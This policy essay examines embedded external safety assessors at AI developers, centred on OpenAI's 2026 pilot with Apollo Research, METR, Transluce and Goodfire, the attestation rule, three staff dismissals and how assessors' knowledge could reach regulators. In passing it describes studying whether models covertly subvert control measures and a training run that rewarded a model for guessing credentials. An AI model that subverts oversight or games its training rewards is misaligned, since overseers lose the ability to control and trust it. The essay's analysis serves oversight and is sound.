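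Although the assessors were in the building, they worked largely from records that OpenAI gave them. Being able to ask about those records helped. They asked how OpenAI had put the datasets together, and requested a fuller set of transcripts when they saw the limits of the first one. They could have sent the same questions by email, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders can do this remotely, but expect it to be easier on site, especially when the answers are sensitive. That is plausible but weaker than premise 4.

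Neither visit shows how much the assessors gained from being on site, because no second team worked from the same records off site.

### The September pledges

In September 2026 the heads of two companies promised much more. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators and promised that the arrangement would be ongoing. He considered such evaluators key to verifying that developers follow the safety practices they describe. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

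The pledges were part of a wider call by company leaders for "pacing the frontier", or controlling how fast the most capable models advance. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as the first step. It makes sense to start there, because a developer's promise to slow down gives rivals little assurance if they can't see how fast it is moving. Apollo welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

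On 22 September, OpenAI gave more detail by publishing four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). These included giving the company time to fix problems before anyone published them. This is normal practice for security holes, since publishing one early helps attackers. The delay is harder to justify for a finding that staff have become careless, because attackers can't exploit it and the public could benefit from hearing about it immediately.

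### The case for letting assessors in

Charnock and colleagues published their paper on 21 September, between the pledges and the first agreements. They use "employee-like access" to mean roughly the access a company gives its own staff who do similar risk assessments, or its senior alignment researchers, rather than access to everything.

The first argument for on-site assessment is that it can be safer than remote access. Remote testers need login credentials that work over the internet, and anyone who stole them might be able to copy the model's weights, remove its safety controls or plant a hidden weakness. On site, the company can make assessors use its own computers in a locked room, as banks do for inspectors from the European Central Bank. These precautions matter more when assessors have deeper access, so a company worried about security has a reason to prefer having them on site.

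They also argue that some risks depend on details of live systems, such as which permissions an agent has and whether anyone reads a monitor's warnings. A company could build a replica for remote testers, but its real systems change constantly and the testers would struggle to check that the replica still matched them. An assessor inside the company can compare what it has told her with what she sees people doing.

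If an incident happens, assessors who already know the systems and have signed the legal agreements can start investigating sooner. Developers could benefit from this too. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of the final version of a model could not have caught the behaviour behind that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. This is a good argument for giving testers early checkpoints, which a company could do remotely. The paper also says that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. That is a better argument for sending people into the company, because it can't share its norms remotely as it can a checkpoint.

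Charnock and colleagues count as a drawback the staff time this would take from both the developer and the assessors. The burden is probably heavier for the assessors, because few organisations can do the work, and the people they send into a company have to give up other work, such as testing models before release.

Assessments also carry legal risks. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant. A developer could reasonably fear that an assessor's notes would end up in court too. While assessments are voluntary, only companies that accept them take this risk. Charnock and colleagues worry that this will discourage developers from taking part, but it is also an argument for requiring every developer to do so.

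### A benefit that developers see as a leak

The remaining drawback is closest to premise 4. Charnock and colleagues expect assessors to pick up tacit as well as explicit knowledge that could help a competitor. They may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to their task. Employees may also tell assessors things over coffee that they would not say through formal channels, including worries they haven't raised with their managers.

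For someone hoping to learn what documents leave out, the things an assessor learns by accident are the whole point of going, but the developer sees them as a leak. The paper suggests that developers limit assessors to the systems their task requires, supervise them, keep them physically apart from unrelated work and screen whatever they take away. These precautions would make leaks less likely, but they would also reduce what an assessor learns by accident. The Glasgow physicists who learned to measure sapphire discovered how patient their Russian visitor was by spending long days beside him, which no list of agreed questions would have covered.

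A cooling-off period avoids much of this conflict because it lets the assessor learn freely but restricts where she may work next. In the United States, some senior bank examiners have to wait a year before they can take paid work from a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues observe that an assessor under strict enough rules could pose less risk than the company's own employees, who may be able to move directly to a rival. For tacit knowledge in particular, a developer would do better to rely on a cooling-off period than on escorts, because escorts can't stop an assessor from remembering what she learned.

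### Four organisations at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced its first phase of embedded assessments. It had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Scale and access |
|---|---|---|
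| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Relevant checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, with METR choosing its own priorities |
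| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests |
| Goodfire | The insides of models during training | Its own analysis platform, with OpenAI's researchers as the main audience |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines subversion as a model undermining the measures that keep it, or its successors, aligned or under control. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish one report on the training claim and another on the other three.

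An assessor who checks a definite claim can find that it is false, while one who simply looks around may come back with little more than a good or bad impression. The claim about training is also well chosen. Anthropic discovered that it had been rewarding a model for guessing credentials, and someone with the training data and a record of changes to the run could look for similar mistakes at OpenAI. But a list of claims also settles in advance what the assessors will look for, so they might miss a problem nobody has thought of.

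Apollo's team will put in 24 person-months, compared with less than one for METR's visit to Anthropic. That is enough time to check many records, but it is short for learning a craft if the weapons designers were right that a newcomer took about five years to become useful. Apollo does have some relevant experience, because it has worked with OpenAI before on how scheming changes during training.

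Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will see raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and a temporary workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems.

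Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI receives the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This restriction covers the models where an inside view would add most, because outsiders can't buy access to them and test them, as they can to some extent with released models. An unredacted version of the report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

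OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for cooling-off periods and requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest. Goodfire is the hardest of the four to see as an independent assessor. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an organisation that works mainly for a developer's own researchers isn't giving the public an independent opinion.

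### The attestation rule

Apollo's agreement allows it to publish what its assessors learn by talking to OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for two days because it was slowing down a training run. Apollo would ask OpenAI to attest to this. If OpenAI agreed, the report would include the fact and say that OpenAI had attested to it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could look for a two-day gap in the monitoring records and report it. If Apollo found no gap, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and how much that weakened Apollo's conclusions.

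There are decent reasons for such a rule. Employees are sometimes wrong, especially about other teams' work, so an assessor who published every remark would publish some false ones. An attestation also commits the company, so if a monitor turns out to have been off for two months, OpenAI can't blame a junior engineer who misspoke. And employees may talk more freely if they know their remarks won't appear in a report.

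The rule works much less well for impressions. Suppose the engineer says that the latest checkpoint "feels off". OpenAI can't reasonably attest that it does. It could confirm that an employee said so, but has little reason to. Apollo could try to turn the remark into a test if it has access to that checkpoint and can work out what to measure. If the test finds something, the report will contain a measurement and nobody will need the engineer's impression. If the test finds nothing, the report won't include her impression, even though the test may have measured the wrong thing, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o did.

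So the rule lets through what Collins calls relational knowledge if the company cooperates or its records contain some trace of it, but blocks most of the knowledge that premise 2 is about.

Readers will also find it hard to interpret a refusal, since OpenAI might decline to confirm a statement because it is false, confidential or embarrassing. Apollo could help by publishing how many attestations it requested on each subject and how many it got. If OpenAI confirmed 18 of 20 statements about its tests and 2 of 20 about its monitoring, readers would learn something even without seeing the statements. Transluce has promised to do something similar for access by reporting what it asked for and what OpenAI approved or declined.

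### How far this is from an employee's access

Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said that employees "help you find your blind spots". If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

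Apollo has also grown more critical in public. When it announced the pilot, it said it was excited. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result. That seems a fair worry, because one of Apollo's four claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which nobody could confirm from one part of one training run.

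OpenAI responds that assessors have deep access where it matters most. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said it was giving them some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, after the pilot.

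Starting small with something new is reasonable. But the claim about standards is only partly right, since the AI Evaluator Forum, a group concerned with independent testing, has published minimum conditions called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document its terms. Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad that OpenAI is running the pilot voluntarily, and should also say clearly that it isn't what Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and didn't mention the September pledge. He suspects the company is backing away from the pledge, but hopes the pilot will serve as a bridge.

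How much the restrictions matter depends on the assessors' purpose. To check whether a training run rewarded subversion, they mainly need the data and records, though access to Slack would help. To learn a team's unwritten standard of "good enough", they would need to see staff argue about borderline cases, and much of that presumably happens on Slack or in unscheduled conversations. The pilot could therefore be a respectable audit but a poor test of premise 4. If Apollo learns nothing that OpenAI couldn't have written down, that may be because the terms kept Apollo's staff away from the kind of knowledge that can't be.

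### Three dismissals

By early October 2026 OpenAI had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. TechCrunch reported that month on allegations that information had gone to METR without permission. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. They say that the investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was developing its policies as it went, that Korbak tried to follow the policies in place at the time, and that close communication was essential to building trust with the investigators. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, says he kept his managers informed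 and took sensitive details out of what he shared. Wang, who had access to an executive's email for recruiting, accidentally opened a sensitive message and, by her account, reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company must be able to stop staff from giving away secrets, even to people with good intentions, and OpenAI may know things that the letter leaves out. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. An employee who has watched METR's main contact lose his job will hesitate to tell Apollo that something bothers him.

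Korbak and colleagues want to protect what they call "high-bandwidth" work with outside organisations. They seem to mean quick, frank exchanges between people who trust one another. Apprentices and visiting physicists also picked up unwritten knowledge this way. Such exchanges are probably the first to stop when staff don't know what they are allowed to say. The letter asks OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outsiders, which would be a good idea even if all three dismissals were justified. A list of approved contacts might help, because the people on it at least know that they may talk.

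The dismissals also drew attention to how much depends on the companies' goodwill. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly too strong because California requires developers to report the most serious incidents to the state, although reporting to the state does not necessarily inform the public. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues more broadly that self-policing is dangerous. Embedded assessors were supposed to help reduce that danger, but they too have access only because the company allows it.

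### The second transfer problem

Suppose that the pilot goes better than its critics expect, and that after four months an assessor has a real feel for OpenAI's models. Shown a new checkpoint, she can tell within an hour that something is wrong with it. An official in Sacramento or Brussels is no better off until she passes this on, and she will mostly have to do so in writing. The argument for sending her then runs into trouble:

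1. A document cannot convey some of what a developer's staff know (premise 2).
2. An assessor acquires this knowledge by working alongside them (premise 4).
3. The assessor reports to officials and the public in documents.
4. So her reports cannot convey it to them either.

The first transfer, from the engineer to the assessor, may succeed completely and still leave the regulator where it started.

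This affects only part of what she learns. An assessor writes much better reports than an engineer, because she knows what officials need to hear and has no product to defend. She can write down the unlogged fix and the testers' unnoticed habit, subject to OpenAI's redactions and the attestation rule. Her judgment about the checkpoint is harder to write down.

The assessor could instead give officials a verdict without trying to convey the judgment behind it. She could write that she sees a 30% chance that one of Apollo's four claims is false. An official could act on that without understanding how she reached it, just as he could take a wine-taster's word that a wine is a Bordeaux. Readers may have to rely on verdicts anyway under OpenAI's terms, because if the company redacts the evidence behind a conclusion, they have only the conclusion and whatever reason they have to trust the people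 who reached it.

NPR reported that a recent METR assessment of how far AI had sped up Anthropic's model development prompted calls for new regulation. METR could put that finding in writing, however, so the episode is better evidence that outsiders listen to assessors they trust than that assessors can pass on tacit knowledge of a model.

A verdict based on feel needs a track record, which embedded assessors don't have yet but could start building now. Before OpenAI releases a model, Apollo's embedded assessors could write fifty sealed predictions about how it will behave in public tests and in ordinary use, and open them a few months later. Colleagues who had read only the published documents could do the same. If the embedded team's predictions were clearly more accurate, that would be the first good evidence for premise 4 in AI. If they were no more accurate, the team's four months inside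 would have added little, at least for this purpose. OpenAI would have to agree to the test, because the predictions would draw on confidential information.

Readers would also have to believe that the assessor was still independent. OpenAI can veto Transluce's choice of staff and decides whether to give them more access. An assessor who hopes for a longer visit next year has a reason to be agreeable. Anyone who works inside a firm can also slowly come to favor its interests.

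A right to escalate also helps by letting the assessor speak to somebody who can act. Under Transluce's terms, disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can also approach the committee directly. A committee can learn more from an assessor in person than from a report, because it can question her at length, ask how sure she is and send her back to check something. It can also demand records that she could not get.

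But the committee belongs to the board of the foundation behind OpenAI, so her warning still wouldn't reach a government. Charnock and colleagues recommend that particularly serious or unresolved concerns go to a government body when other mechanisms have failed. A government official would then hear about the problem late and have to judge it quickly with no background. Escalation also suits definite complaints, and an assessor who can say only that a checkpoint feels off would be in much the same position before a committee as the engineer was with her colleague.

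Putting government staff on site would remove one handover, because the regulator would employ someone with firsthand experience of the model. She would still have to convey what she knew to colleagues in the agency unless she also had the authority to decide. At Davis-Besse, what the NRC's specialists knew about acid corrosion never reached the agency's resident inspectors. The developer's employees might also be more guarded with a government official than with Apollo.

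A regulator could narrow the gap without permanently placing staff at OpenAI. It could have the assessor attend when it makes a decision about a model, so that officials can ask her questions her report doesn't answer. It could also send two or three of its staff to work beside the assessors for a few weeks, with each person judging the same transcripts separately before they compare answers. Those officials wouldn't become experts in OpenAI's models, but they would understand every later report better. Either arrangement would need OpenAI's consent or a law, because the assessors have promised to keep much of what they see confidential.

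The easiest improvement would be a law requiring the company to send a regulator a copy of Transluce's unredacted findings, which will already go to the company's board committee. This wouldn't pass on tacit knowledge, but most of what the assessors learn can probably go in that document, including their findings about models the public will never use.

Embedded assessors can't replace a regulator, because they have no power to demand a file, delay a release or punish a false statement. Transluce writes that assessments like its own cannot replace other forms of oversight. It can tell the public if OpenAI refuses one of its requests for access, whereas the European Commission can fine a company that refuses it access to a model it is entitled to evaluate.
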